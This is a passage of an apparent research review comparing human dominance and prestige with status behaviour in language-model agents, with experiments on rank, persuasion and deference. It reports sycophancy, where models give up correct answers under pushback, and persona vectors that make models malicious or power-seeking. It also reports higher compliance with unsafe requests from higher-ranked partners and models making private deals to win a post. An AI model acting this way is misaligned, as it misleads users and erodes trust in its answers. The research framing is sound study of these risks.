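Dominance affects status more where norms against coercion are weak. In *On the dynamics of social hierarchy*, Redhead, Cheng and colleagues expect it to raise people's rank in groups that treat bullying and violence as normal. Breaking a norm can make a person look dominant because it suggests they can withstand the punishment. In *Rebels with a cause*, van Kleef and colleagues found that people associate breaking norms with dominance and following them with prestige.

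However, the association with prestige depends on whose norms a person breaks, and defying outsiders for the sake of one's own group can earn respect. In one of their experiments, participants read about a graduation ceremony where a student club (a fraternity or sorority) and the university had different dress rules. Participants gave more support as a leader to someone who followed the club's rule and broke the university's than to someone who did the reverse, and they saw the first person as both dominant and prestigious.

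### How four Colombian communities treated dominant people

Most evidence on leveling comes from anthropologists' descriptions or from experiments about imaginary people. *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance in rural Colombian social networks* (Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues, 2025) measured it among 496 adults who knew one another. Participants were shown photographs of the adults in their community and put tokens on those they considered especially dominant or prestigious, and on those they feared, trusted or liked.

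They also played three games with real money, in which they made private decisions about the people in the photographs. The stakes averaged about $45, or two days' pay at the minimum wage.

- In the giving game, participants could keep a sum of coins or give some to others.
- In the taking game, each photograph had a coin on it, which participants could take or leave.
- In the punishment game, they could pay 1,000 pesos to reduce someone else's earnings by 4,000.

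In all four communities, people were more likely to fear, distrust and pay to punish someone they saw as dominant. They were also more likely to take that person's coin in three of the communities, but less likely to in the coastal one. They generally gave more to people they saw as prestigious, trusted them more, took from them less and punished them less.

Dominant people did have some advantages. Except in the smallest community, people were somewhat more likely to befriend, like and give coins to those they saw as dominant, perhaps because dominant people often have a say in local decisions. In three communities, dominant people also tended to give money to those who saw them as dominant, which might help them keep allies. These advantages were much smaller than those of prestige, and dominant people ended up with less money from others' decisions.

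Participants were more likely to punish dominant people, but they rarely punished anyone. They took the coin in 57% of possible cases but paid to punish someone in fewer than 1%. Every choice was also private, so nobody had to worry about revenge. The games are good evidence that people resent those who dominate them, but weaker evidence that people act on this resentment in daily life, where the dominant person could find out who did it. The games also don't measure whatever dominant people gain from being forceful elsewhere.

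### Insecure rank and formal authority

People with high rank have something to lose, and some protect their rank at the group's expense. Maner and Case describe tactics that dominant leaders use to do this. For example, a sales manager might keep a gifted new colleague away from important clients, which removes a rival but costs the firm money.

People have more chances to rise by dominance when a hierarchy is unsettled. Reviewing earlier research, Redhead, Cheng and colleagues note that dominance seems to work best among children when they move from one school to the next and nobody yet knows who ranks where.

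Formal authority makes dominance easier because it comes with control over rewards and punishments. A supervisor who can cancel someone's shifts doesn't need physical strength to intimidate them. According to Zeng and colleagues, people with institutional power tend to turn to dominant tactics especially when they lose prestige. Insecurity gives them a reason to intimidate people with the power they already have.

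Authority also makes dominance and prestige harder to tell apart. If people assume that an official got the job through ability, the official may have both respect and the power to punish. Zeng and colleagues mention shamans, whom people in otherwise egalitarian societies often both respect and fear.

### Rival groups, hard times and the choice of a leader

People usually prefer prestigious leaders, but Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) note that signs of dominance gain support in unpredictable or threatening environments. *When the appeal of a dominant leader is greater than a prestige leader* (Kakkar and Sivanathan, 2017) describes an experiment that gave a neutral face the features of either George W. Bush or John Kerry. Participants preferred the more masculine Bush version as a wartime leader and the Kerry version as a peacetime leader, though the sample was only 57 people.

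A leader who uses dominance against outsiders may gain prestige among followers. Jiménez, Flitton and Mesoudi argue that a president who bombs another country may be admired at home for protecting the nation. Maner and Case discuss a shift from "me versus you" to "us versus them". A rival group can turn a leader's attention away from competitors inside the group, so rivalry may increase coercion between groups while reducing it within them.

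Kakkar and Sivanathan argue that economic uncertainty works like an outside threat. In their account, hardship makes people feel they have lost control over their lives, so they look for a decisive leader to restore it. Kakkar and Sivanathan tested this in three studies.

The first surveyed 750 Americans on the day of the last 2016 debate between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. A separate group had rated Trump higher than Clinton on dominance and lower on prestige. People in areas with more poverty, unemployment and empty housing were more likely to prefer Trump to Clinton. But they were also more likely to want neither candidate, and a desire for a dominant leader does not explain that.

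In the second study, 1,403 Americans described the local leader they would like, using questions adapted from the scales for dominance and prestige. Those in areas with more economic uncertainty wanted more dominance and less prestige. The third study used a survey of 138,323 people in 69 countries. Where unemployment had risen, people were slightly more in favour of a strong leader who could ignore parliament and elections, and a feeling of having little control partly explained the link.

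Jiménez, Flitton and Mesoudi (2021), in *When do people prefer dominant over prestigious political leaders?*, later found that uncertainty predicted support for prestigious leaders too. They used responses to the same international survey from 52,325 people in 54 countries. They measured uncertainty by people's own difficulties instead of national unemployment. They measured support for prestigious leaders with a question on whether experts, rather than the government, should make decisions.

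People who had gone without food or medicine, or who worried about losing their job, were more favourable toward both the strong leader and the experts, by almost exactly the same amount. Worries about war had a similar effect on both preferences. Feeling little control did not reliably predict either one, which counts against Kakkar and Sivanathan's explanation. But people who had gone without a cash income, or who worried about terrorism, were slightly less favourable toward both kinds of leader.

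Jiménez and colleagues conclude that hard times may increase the desire for leadership in general. Another possibility is that people who cannot afford food are just fed up with their current politicians, since both survey questions describe government without elected politicians. The researchers acknowledge that their questions describe dictators and technocrats, who are quite different from feared or respected people in a small group.

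They also reanalysed the election survey. Adding the local economy to a model of people's voting intentions raised the share of variation it explained only from 22.2% to 22.7%, and political ideology was a much better predictor. Liberals tended to see Trump as dominant and Clinton as prestigious, while conservatives tended to see the reverse, so a voter who wanted Trump did not necessarily want a dominant leader.

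The best remaining evidence for a specific effect on dominance is the survey of 1,403 Americans, which Jiménez and colleagues did not reanalyse. It asked directly about dominance and prestige, and uncertainty moved them in opposite directions. But neither result was statistically strong (*p* = .035 for dominance and .016 for prestige), and people in poor areas may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure.

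None of these studies tested whether hardship makes people dominate others themselves. Someone who votes for an intimidating leader expects the leader to do the intimidating and takes little personal risk, whereas someone who threatens a colleague may lose a friend or a job. Evidence about people's own conduct has to come from other work, such as Andrews-Fearon and Davidai's research on zero-sum beliefs. In *When all is unequal, the rich get dominant*, people described themselves as more dominant if they considered their own social and economic position high and, to a smaller degree, if they perceived more inequality. This evidence is more relevant, but people may not behave as they describe themselves.

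### Conditions that favour prestige

Prestige requires a skill that others want to learn or benefit from. It also helps if they can tell who has the skill. Villagers can judge a fisherman by his catch, but most patients can't judge a surgeon's technique. Zeng and colleagues expect confident people to gain undeserved prestige more often in large societies, where work is specialised and strangers meet only briefly.

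People must also be free to choose whom to follow. Relational mobility is how freely people in a society can form and leave relationships. Earlier research cited in *Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies* found more cooperation where mobility is higher. A cook who can easily find another job has little reason to put up with a chef who throws pans, so the chef has to offer something better, such as good training. Zeng and colleagues expect dominance to matter more where people cannot easily leave. Fear is a poor way to keep followers who are free to choose, though influence can still be unequal among them, as the dot experiment by Morgan and colleagues showed.

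Repeated contact is the third condition. People can recognise a loud voice or a threatening manner within minutes, but they need time to learn who gives good advice. Redhead, Cheng and colleagues therefore predicted that both strategies would work when a group first met but that only prestige would keep raising people's rank. At first, group members rely on poor signs of skill, such as a reputation in an unrelated field. Later they can see who succeeds and whom others consult, and being consulted brings a person still more prestige. The researchers tested this prediction with student project groups that worked together for a 16-week semester, with part of their grade at stake.

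Their prediction agrees with research that Durkee and colleagues cite, in which the early effect of dominance faded. But Zeng and colleagues describe a study of more than 350 business students in which the effect grew. Students whose teammates rated them as dominant at the start had more influence a month later, even after the researchers accounted for their initial influence. A month may be too short for a team to turn against a domineering member, or the students may have valued forcefulness more than other groups do. Repeated contact probably helps people who rely on prestige, but it doesn't reliably make dominance less effective.

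### Predictions for an agent that had learned the human pattern

A program that had learned nothing from people, and only calculated its payoffs, would also make fewer threats when fights became costlier or its partners could leave. More informative tests change something that affects people but leaves the payoffs alone, such as describing the same task as a contest or as a joint project. With that caution, an agent that had learned the human pattern should use threats more often when:

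- the prize is larger, or a failed threat costs less;
- only one party can have the resource, or the agent's instructions describe the situation as zero-sum;
- its partner cannot leave and has no help to withhold;
- the group has no norm against threats, or its members cannot act together to punish them;
- its own rank is insecure, especially if it controls others' rewards and punishments;
- the other party belongs to a rival group.

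It should rely more on displaying skill and giving help when:

- others need what it knows and can check whether it is right;
- they can choose whom to follow or work with;
- it expects to deal with them again.

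## How training on human text could pass on status strategies

Suppose again that an AI agent sharing a server threatens to withhold a data file. This could have any of three causes. People write threats like this in disputes, so a model trained to predict text learns when one is likely to come next. Post-training may have discouraged threats against users without changing how the model treats other programs. Or developers may have rewarded the agent for getting server time, including when it got that time by making threats.

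The three sources can act together, but they predict different patterns.

| Source | What it should produce | What the behaviour should depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | Both strategies, each where people would use it | The character the model plays and the wording of the situation, even if the payoffs stay the same |
| Post-training | Few threats, but more agreement, flattery and displays of competence | The stage of training, so an assistant should differ from its base model |
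| Incentives | Whichever strategy earns more reward | The payoffs, whatever the wording |

### Text prediction

To predict the next line of a story well, a model has to learn how a bully talks to a victim, how an expert answers a beginner and how a clerk writes to a director. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe pretraining, the text-prediction stage, as learning to simulate many characters, one of which becomes the assistant. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) suggests that models may form hierarchies because they learn from text full of human social patterns.

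Some of these characters appear very early in training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. They had these copies continue stories about a man named Alex, who meant to cause harm in some versions and was harmless in others. They subtracted the model's average internal activity in the harmless stories from that in the harmful ones. Adding this difference, called a persona vector, to the model's activity made its answers more malicious.

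Moskvoretskii and colleagues found working persona vectors after about 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early copies of the model still changed the finished assistant's behaviour. Their "evil" character harms and manipulates people, which overlaps with dominance but is broader. They did not look for a prestige vector.

Training a model on text with more commands doesn't necessarily make it bossier. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) describes models given extra training on text from different fields. The scientific and mathematical text had nearly twice as many commands as the other text, but the model trained on it did not score high on extraversion. The paper calls the result a "Polite Lecturer". This makes sense if models learn what commands are for, since a textbook instruction to solve an equation isn't a threat.

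If models learn status strategies from human text, base models should show the human pattern most clearly. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) found that base versions of the Qwen3 models reproduced the spread of people's survey answers better than post-trained versions did, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. This offers some support, but the survey answers were opinions, and a model could match people's opinions without treating rivals as people do.

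### A simulated market for status symbols

In a more direct test, researchers put language-model agents in a small society and observed what they bought. The test relies on an idea that Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) apply to both people and machines in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They argue that people often act by completing a pattern, in effect asking what someone like them does in this kind of situation. In their account, conventions last because people have followed them before and because others show approval or disapproval.

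Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, used this idea to predict when agents would seek status symbols. Let *a* be an act that signals status, such as buying a Rolex, *c* the situation, and *m* an agent's memories of other people's status symbols. The prediction is:

*P*(*a* | *c*, *m*) > *P*(*a* | *c*)

In words, an agent that has seen others' status symbols should be more likely to buy one than the same agent without those memories.

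Cross and colleagues gave 50 agents, all running on the language model Gemma-3-27B, the life stories of imaginary people in Los Angeles. Some had around $500 and others had more than $100,000. On each of five simulated days, the agents traded food, clothes, gadgets and accessories, went through events such as a day at work, and then went on a first date with someone new. Each agent learned one thing its date was wearing, and the two talked for 80 turns. In the comparison condition, the agents only traded. The researchers ran each condition ten times and measured how much of the trade went to high-status goods.

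| Condition | Share of purchases | Share of bids |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 21% | 12% |
| Dates | 35% | 31% |
| Dates, with prices fixed | 48% | 45% |
| Invented brands, no dates | 18% | 19% |
| Invented brands, dates | 29% | 33% |

Dates made agents more interested in status goods, as predicted, and also drove up prices. Demand for one collectible doll, the Labubu, even rose with its price, by about 1.45% for each 1% increase.

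When Cross and colleagues fixed the prices, agents bought even more status goods, so rising prices weren't causing the demand. High prices could still have been part of the appeal, because a Chanel handbag still cost far more than a cheap shirt. The invented brands show that agents didn't need to remember Chanel or Rolex from their training text, but they could still have recognised the invented goods as luxuries because the descriptions and prices were similar.

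The effect extended beyond shopping. Agents chose to repost political outrage 42% of the time when they were with a date and 29% when they weren't, and chose a large public donation 35% of the time with a date and 26% without. Agents with life stories from Kerala, India, mostly took cow's milk in their coffee, while those from Los Angeles favoured oat milk or black coffee. The model had evidently learned different customs for different people, and being with a date strengthened some of them.

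Approval and disapproval also affected demand. In another version, Cross and colleagues added "influencers" who called mainstream luxury inauthentic and praised vintage cameras and corduroy blazers. Demand for the vintage goods rose sharply, but the price of the Chanel handbag stayed high.

This is good evidence that a language model can adapt its status displays to its audience, roughly as people do, but poor evidence that it has a status motive. The agents were playing human characters and had to answer what a person like them would do before acting. A character with a date that evening also has a practical reason to buy good clothes. And no agent could threaten another, so the simulation tested displays of wealth, taste and generosity, which are closer to prestige than to dominance.

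### Post-training

Nearly all the examples, ratings and written principles in post-training favour helpful and polite conduct. A reply that bullies the user gets a bad rating, so post-training should make threats rarer.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues observed some of this in OLMo-3. When developers trained the model to imitate example answers, only the vector for impoliteness weakened. The vectors for evil and for flattering agreement weakened at the next stage, when developers trained the model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. But all of them still had some effect on the finished assistant, so post-training had weakened these characters without removing them.

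*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports something similar. When researchers strengthened internal features of several finished assistants, about 20% of the features they tried led to broadly harmful behaviour. Most of these features shared a theme of pursuing power and control and treating ethical limits as obstacles.

Ordinary conversation can also move a model away from its assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes this happening to Llama 3.3 70B as it talked with a simulated user in emotional distress. A long contest between rival agents is even less like the conversations that raters usually judge, so a model's politeness toward users may not carry over.

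#### Agreeing with the user

Post-training could also encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. If raters prefer agreement, a model can get better ratings by giving in. It would then behave like a nervous subordinate, or like a pupil who flatters a teacher to stay in favour.

It's harder to measure than it seems, because a model may stick to its answer only because it was very certain to begin with. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated the two. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". They then calculated:

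lead = ln(probability of the model's own answer ÷ probability of the suggested answer)

push = lead before the claim − lead after it

Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong answer, B, 20%. The right answer leads B by ln 3, or about 1.1, in log-odds. The assistant trained from this model gives the two answers 97% and 1%, a lead of about 4.6. If a user's claim that B is correct shifts the log-odds by 1.5 toward B in both models, the base model switches to B and the assistant doesn't. Counting changed answers would make the assistant look more independent, though the claim shifted both models' log-odds equally.

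In this part of the experiment, base models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to a claim from a stranger who was usually wrong. Post-training mostly preserved this ranking.

The difference was bigger in conversation. After a model answered, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that Yao and colleagues could measure mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained version gave them up more often than its base model did. Even on the 20% of questions where their confidence was highest, the released assistants gave up between 6% and 52% of their correct answers.

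Naming a wrong alternative swayed models even more. When the user suggested one after the model had answered, post-trained models switched to it on 61 to 100% of the questions they had got right. When the same suggestion came before the answer, they followed it on 12 to 52%. Most gave in almost as readily when certain as when unsure. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing the objection as evidence would keep the answers it was most certain of.

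*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reached a different conclusion about where this behaviour begins. Huang and Cai followed 30 open models through 741 saved copies. Each trial used a short moral story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, so every copy had the same position to defend. Then the user disagreed, or made a neutral remark for comparison.

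Most of the models already gave in to opposing opinions before post-training, which sometimes increased the tendency and sometimes reduced it. In OLMo-3 7B, the sharpest rise came late in pretraining, when developers added text containing instructions. Within 2,000 training steps, an opposing opinion went from raising the chance that the model changed its verdict by 24 percentage points to raising it by 59.

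Yao and colleagues asked mainly about facts and let the models choose their own answers, while Huang and Cai asked about morals and supplied the first verdict. A model may be more willing to drop a verdict it didn't choose. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the parts that carry a user's stated opinion already exist in the base model and post-training amplifies them, which suggests that both stages of training contribute to sycophancy.

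The OLMo-3 result also complicates any comparison between a base model and an assistant. Developers now include assistant-style text in pretraining data, so a base model's behaviour no longer reflects only what it learned from ordinary human writing.

A sycophantic model may agree with everyone, whatever their rank, because agreement earned good ratings. Its sycophancy would count as deference only if it yielded more to people of higher rank, and even then it might just be treating a professor's opinion as better evidence.

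#### Displays of competence

People often gain influence by sounding sure of themselves, and post-training may lead models to sound sure too. In Yao and colleagues' study, the released assistants typically gave their chosen answer a probability of 89 to 100%, well above their accuracy. Post-training had made them much more certain but, on most of the question sets, only slightly more accurate. These probabilities are internal rather than stated, but an assistant that stated its answers with the same certainty would seem more expert than it is.

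### Why questionnaires are weak evidence

Giving a model a personality test is much easier than building a simulated society, but the test relies on the model's description of its own conduct, which may be wrong. A scale's name can also mislead. The "dominance" scores in *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026) measure assertiveness and control, which need not involve threats.

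In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared how models described themselves with how they behaved. They first gave personality questionnaires to six base models and the six assistants made from them. The assistants described themselves as more agreeable, more open to experience and less anxious than the base models did, and most of their answers varied less from one attempt to the next. This would be expected if post-training taught them to sound like pleasant, stable people.

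Han and colleagues then gave 12 assistants tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically reliable. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had no reliable effect on how often it gave in to users. For Qwen3 235B, one of the largest models, 82% of the links went in the predicted direction. Newer models may therefore be more consistent, but confirming this would require testing their behavior.

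A prompt can also easily change a model's answers. In *More Than Just Style* (2026), one model favoured feeling over thinking in 48% of its answers. A prompt describing one personality raised this to 96%, and a prompt describing the opposite personality cut it to 2%. The researchers used these scores only to check that the prompts had worked, and studied behaviour with separate tasks.

Post-training may even widen the gap between a model's answers and its conduct. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) discusses earlier research in which models showed little prejudice when a prompt mentioned someone's race, but substantial prejudice when only the person's dialect suggested it. Similarly, an assistant might reject bullying on a questionnaire but still coerce a rival in a task that doesn't mention bullying.

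### Incentives without human text

Reward can produce dominance in agents that have never seen a word of human writing. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, demonstrated this with a game called Chicken Coop. Reinforcement learning means adjusting a program, over many attempts, toward the choices that earn it more reward. Here the programs were small neural networks in groups of six. In each round the six split into random pairs, and each agent knew only which opponent it was facing. It could play Hawk or Dove, for these rewards:

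| | Opponent plays Dove | Opponent plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays Dove | 0 | −2 |
| Agent plays Hawk | 5 | −10 |

If the agents couldn't tell each other apart, they would do equally well with either choice when everyone played Hawk 5/13 of the time, or about 38%. Each would then lose about 0.77 points a round on average. A pair with a settled ranking does better, averaging 1.5 points per agent, because one gets 5 and the other loses 2. The lower-ranking agent does worse than it would without a ranking, but it can't gain by fighting back, because it loses 10 points instead of 2 if it plays Hawk against an opponent that always plays Hawk.

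Rachum and colleagues trained 300 groups of agents, which settled into 248 different hierarchies. The agents all followed the same rules, so the design didn't determine which would rank highest. The hierarchies became weaker when the researchers scrambled the information about who was playing whom, since an agent can't keep giving way to a particular rival if it doesn't know which rival it is facing.

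The agents also enforced their hierarchies. A higher-ranking agent kept playing Hawk against those below it, so when a subordinate also played Hawk, both usually lost 10 points.

The agents could even pass on a hierarchy. The researchers moved two experienced agents into a group with four untrained ones. The newcomers' ranks relative to one another came to match the original hierarchy with a typical accuracy of 80%, compared with about 50% by chance. Higher-ranking agents presumably taught the newcomers their ranks by punishing some of them more than others.

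An experiment now mainly of historical interest showed that reward can also teach agents to learn from successful peers. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) trained agents to visit several tiles on a grid in a hidden order. Agents earned 1 point for each correct step and lost 1.5 for each wrong one. Each agent's colour changed from red to blue as it collected rewards and went back to red after a mistake, so the others could see who was doing well. The researchers meant the colour as a prestige cue.

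Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning took the safe first point and stopped, even with an expert beside them, because watching someone else succeed gave them no reward to learn from. The researchers then trained them to predict what they would see next as well. Most of these agents learned to wait while the expert found the right order and then follow that order, and they outscored the expert. When mistakes carried no penalty, agents did not come to rely on others.

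This resembles the theory that people copy the successful because learning alone is difficult. But the experts received no help or deference in return, so the experiment reproduced only the copying half of prestige. The main comparisons varied the training method and the experts' skill but not the colours, so we can't tell from them how much the followers used the colours.

A language model that threatens a rival or follows an expert may therefore have learned to do so from reward, from human text or from both. Researchers can help distinguish these sources by rewording the situation without changing the payoffs. If the behaviour disappears when a boss and an intern are relabelled as two numbered programs, it probably depended on the human wording.

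### A test for a status motive

None of these experiments can establish a status motive. In Chicken Coop, high rank always earned more points, so agents that cared only about points would have competed for it. Rachum and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for high rank in future versions. Convincing evidence would require an agent to sacrifice something for rank in several unrelated settings, when rank doesn't help with its task and it hasn't been prompted to care about rank.

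Suppose an agent has 100 credits, and checking one report costs 1 credit. Its only task is to check as many reports as it can. For 10 credits, it can buy the title "Senior Analyst", which will appear beside its name in a shared log, but it could then check only 90 reports. The agent is told that the title brings no credits, permissions or influence, and it answers questions correctly to show that it understands this.

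Some agents might buy anything on offer, so other runs should offer a blue border for the same price. Here are two imaginary outcomes:

| | Bought the title | Bought the border |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 30 of 100 runs | 28 of 100 runs |
| Outcome 2 | 30 of 100 runs | 2 of 100 runs |

In the first outcome, the agent wastes credits on decorations whether or not they signify rank. In the second, something about rank affects its choices, but there are still other explanations. For example, it may be buying the title in case it proves useful. Researchers could let it work for several rounds, with results showing that the title changes nothing. If it then stops buying, the possible usefulness was probably the reason. If it continues, they can raise the price to find out how many reports it will give up.

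The agent may also be playing a part. The title "Senior Analyst" suggests an office, and people in stories about offices often want promotions. The researchers should repeat the test with numbered ranks and no workplace, and with prompts that describe either a modest character or an ambitious one. If the agent buys rank only when it plays the ambitious character, the motive came from the prompt. The agents in the simulated market would not pass this part of the test, because they were given human life stories and situations such as dressing for a first date.

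Researchers should then give the same agent similar choices while it writes code, trades or schedules meetings, with rank shown in other ways, such as a place in a list or a number of followers. To separate the two strategies, they could let the agent choose between buying a notice that others seek its advice and buying one that others are afraid to refuse it. Preferring the first would suggest that it wants prestige, while preferring the second would suggest that it wants dominance.

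An agent that never buys rank may still threaten others when threats help with its task, so it is not necessarily safe. An agent could also acquire a status motive from reward alone. If rank brought reward throughout training, the agent might keep pursuing rank after the reward stopped.

The Chicken Coop agents could not show whether this had happened to them. If a penalty of 8 points were suddenly added for prevailing over a rival, a win would bring −3 points instead of 5, but the agents could learn this only by losing points. Researchers can tell a language model about such a change in advance. If the model understands that gaining rank now brings a net loss, and still accepts that loss in one unrelated task after another, it has a status motive, whether that came from human text or from reward.

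## How language models treat partners of higher and lower rank

People often defer to someone's rank before they know whether that person is good at the task. According to expectation states theory, which sociologists developed in the 1970s, they do this because they guess ability from characteristics such as occupation or gender. When strangers work on a task together, they give more chances to speak to whoever they expect to contribute most, and they judge that person's suggestions more favourably. That person then gains more influence, which seems to confirm the guess.

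In 1972, Joseph Berger and two colleagues tested the theory on Air Force enlisted personnel. Participants judged whether a rectangle was more black or more white, saw a partner's answer and then made a final choice. Those who believed their partner was an officer switched to their partner's answer more often than those who believed their partner ranked below them, even though military rank was irrelevant to the task.

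### The film review experiment

In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Emilio Barkett adapted this experiment for language models. Two models each read the same film review and rated it from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Each was then shown its partner's status and both ratings, and could revise its own. The prompt described taking a partner's judgement into account as legitimate and valuable. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating toward its partner's by more than 0.01.

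Some trials paired two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and others paired GPT-4.1 nano with the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Depending on the trial, the prompts called one partner a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", gave both equal standing, or didn't mention status. Each row below covers about 500 trials.

| Pair | Status | GPT-4.1 nano deferred | Its partner deferred |
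|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | First senior, partner junior | 24% | 59% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Stronger model senior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Weaker model senior | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | None given | 76% | 75% |

When two copies of the same model were paired, the one labeled senior deferred less than it did as an equal, and the one labeled junior deferred more. When a stronger model was paired with a weaker one, only the "senior" label on the stronger model made much difference, cutting its deference from 76% to 37%. The weaker model deferred in 74 to 78% of trials whatever its label.

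Barkett suggests that the models can tell to some extent which of them is more capable, so the weaker one treats disagreement as a sign that it is wrong. But the prompts never named the partner's model, and when the two had equal standing, the stronger model deferred about as often as the weaker one.

A simpler explanation is that the deference rates cover all trials, including those in which the two ratings already matched and neither model could defer. Two copies of one model probably agree more often than two different models do. Suppose a model moves toward its partner in 80% of disagreements. If the partners disagree on 55% of reviews, it defers in 44% of trials, and if they disagree on 95%, it defers in 76%. These rates are close to the actual figures for partners of equal standing, so the models may not have detected which of them was more capable.

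This would also explain why the "junior" label had no effect on GPT-4.1 nano in the mixed pairs, since it may already have been deferring almost whenever it could. But it can't explain the drop to 37%. The junior partner moved toward GPT-4.1 nano in 78% of those trials, so the two must have disagreed in at least that many. The "senior" label did make GPT-4.1 nano hold its position. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have ignored the labels.

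In an earlier pilot, the prompts described only credentials and expertise, and the gap between senior and junior was 6 percentage points, which could easily have been chance (*p* = .23). The 35-point gap between identical models appeared after Barkett rewrote the prompts to specify whose judgement takes precedence. GPT-4.1 nano may therefore have been following an instruction about how to weigh two ratings, which is also how Barkett interprets the result. Berger's participants deferred to an officer without any such instruction.

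### Principals and teachers

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave models ordinary jobs instead of explicit rules about whose view counts. Six models played 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher, head chef and sous chef, or bishop and priest, in conversations of up to 15 turns. The table compares GPT-5 with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model.

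| Measure | GPT-5, lower rank | GPT-5, higher rank | Qwen, lower rank | Qwen, higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "me" and "my", share of words | 1.15% | 0.77% | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| "We", "us" and "our", share of words | 3.15% | 3.71% | 0.80% | 0.79% |
| Language coordination, out of 8 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Persuaded the partner | 15.7% | 18.2% | 25.0% | 30.9% |
| Partner complied with an unsafe request | 5.2% | 7.4% | 8.1% | 11.5% |

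In human groups, leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than other members. GPT-5 reproduced this pattern, and Qwen did not.

Language coordination means adjusting one's use of common words, such as articles and prepositions, toward a partner's habits. If pronouns make up 1% of what principals say to one another and 4% of what teachers say to one another, a principal whose rate rises to 3% when talking to a teacher is coordinating. Vijjini and colleagues counted how many of eight word types shifted this way. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reports that lower-ranking agents coordinated more, as lower-ranking people tend to, but the differences were not statistically reliable.

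Each persuasion test began with an argument from a collection of persuasive dialogues, and GPT-5 judged whether the other agent was persuaded. With all six models, the persuader succeeded more often when it had the higher rank. When a superior made a request that an assistant should refuse, the models also complied more often.

These differences were consistent but small. Rank raised GPT-5's success at persuasion by only 2.5 percentage points. Human checkers agreed with the judge in about 80% of cases, and a judge might mistake a subordinate's politeness for agreement.

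Vijjini and colleagues also tried to remove the effects by defining each one in the prompt and telling the models to avoid it. Qwen changed only a little. GPT-5 was persuaded less than 2% of the time and complied with less than 0.4% of unsafe requests, regardless of the other party's rank. But the prompt seems to have made GPT-5 resist everyone, not just superiors, since persuaders of higher rank still did slightly better (1.8% against 1.6%). Its pronoun use also still varied with rank.

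Larger models generally showed smaller effects of rank on persuasion. The gap was 1.8 points for Qwen 2.5 72B, much smaller than for the 7B version. The Llama 3.1 evidence is less clear, because the paper gives the 70B version's gap as 1.6 points in one table and 5.6 in another, and the second figure is close to the 8B version's 6.1.

The stage of training made little difference to the persuasion gap. Vijjini and colleagues compared versions of Mistral 7B and OLMo 32B trained only on example answers with versions also trained on people's preferences between answers. The gap was 3.4 and 3.8 points for the two Mistral versions, and 2.7 and 2.9 for the two OLMo versions. They conclude that the effects of rank on persuasion and compliance come mainly from pretraining and the conversation itself. That is plausible, but they tested no base models, so the models could also have learned these effects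 from the example answers.

### Experts, bosses and instructions

Both studies test deference to rank rather than the pursuit of it, because the researchers assigned the titles and no model could gain or lose one. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) let models compete for a manager's post. When the post came with a salary, five of the six models made private deals to win or keep it. The salary is enough to explain those deals, so they aren't evidence of a status motive either.

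The titles also combine two reasons to defer. A "senior expert and team leader" presumably knows more, which is a basis for prestige, and can give orders, which makes dominance possible.

A person's expertise can sway a model even when that person has no authority over it. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models exam questions, each followed by a line saying that someone with a stated qualification thought a particular answer was right. On one set of medical questions, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 54% without a suggestion. A wrong suggestion lowered its score by 2 points when it came from a first-year student and by 36 when it came from a board-certified physician. When the physician was right, the score rose by 38 points. Following experts therefore helps the model as long as they are usually right.

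Authority bias means giving a claim more weight than the evidence justifies because of its source's standing. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found that attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source" made seven of eight models abandon 45 to 88% of their correct trivia answers. A user who claimed to be an expert had less effect on most of the models.

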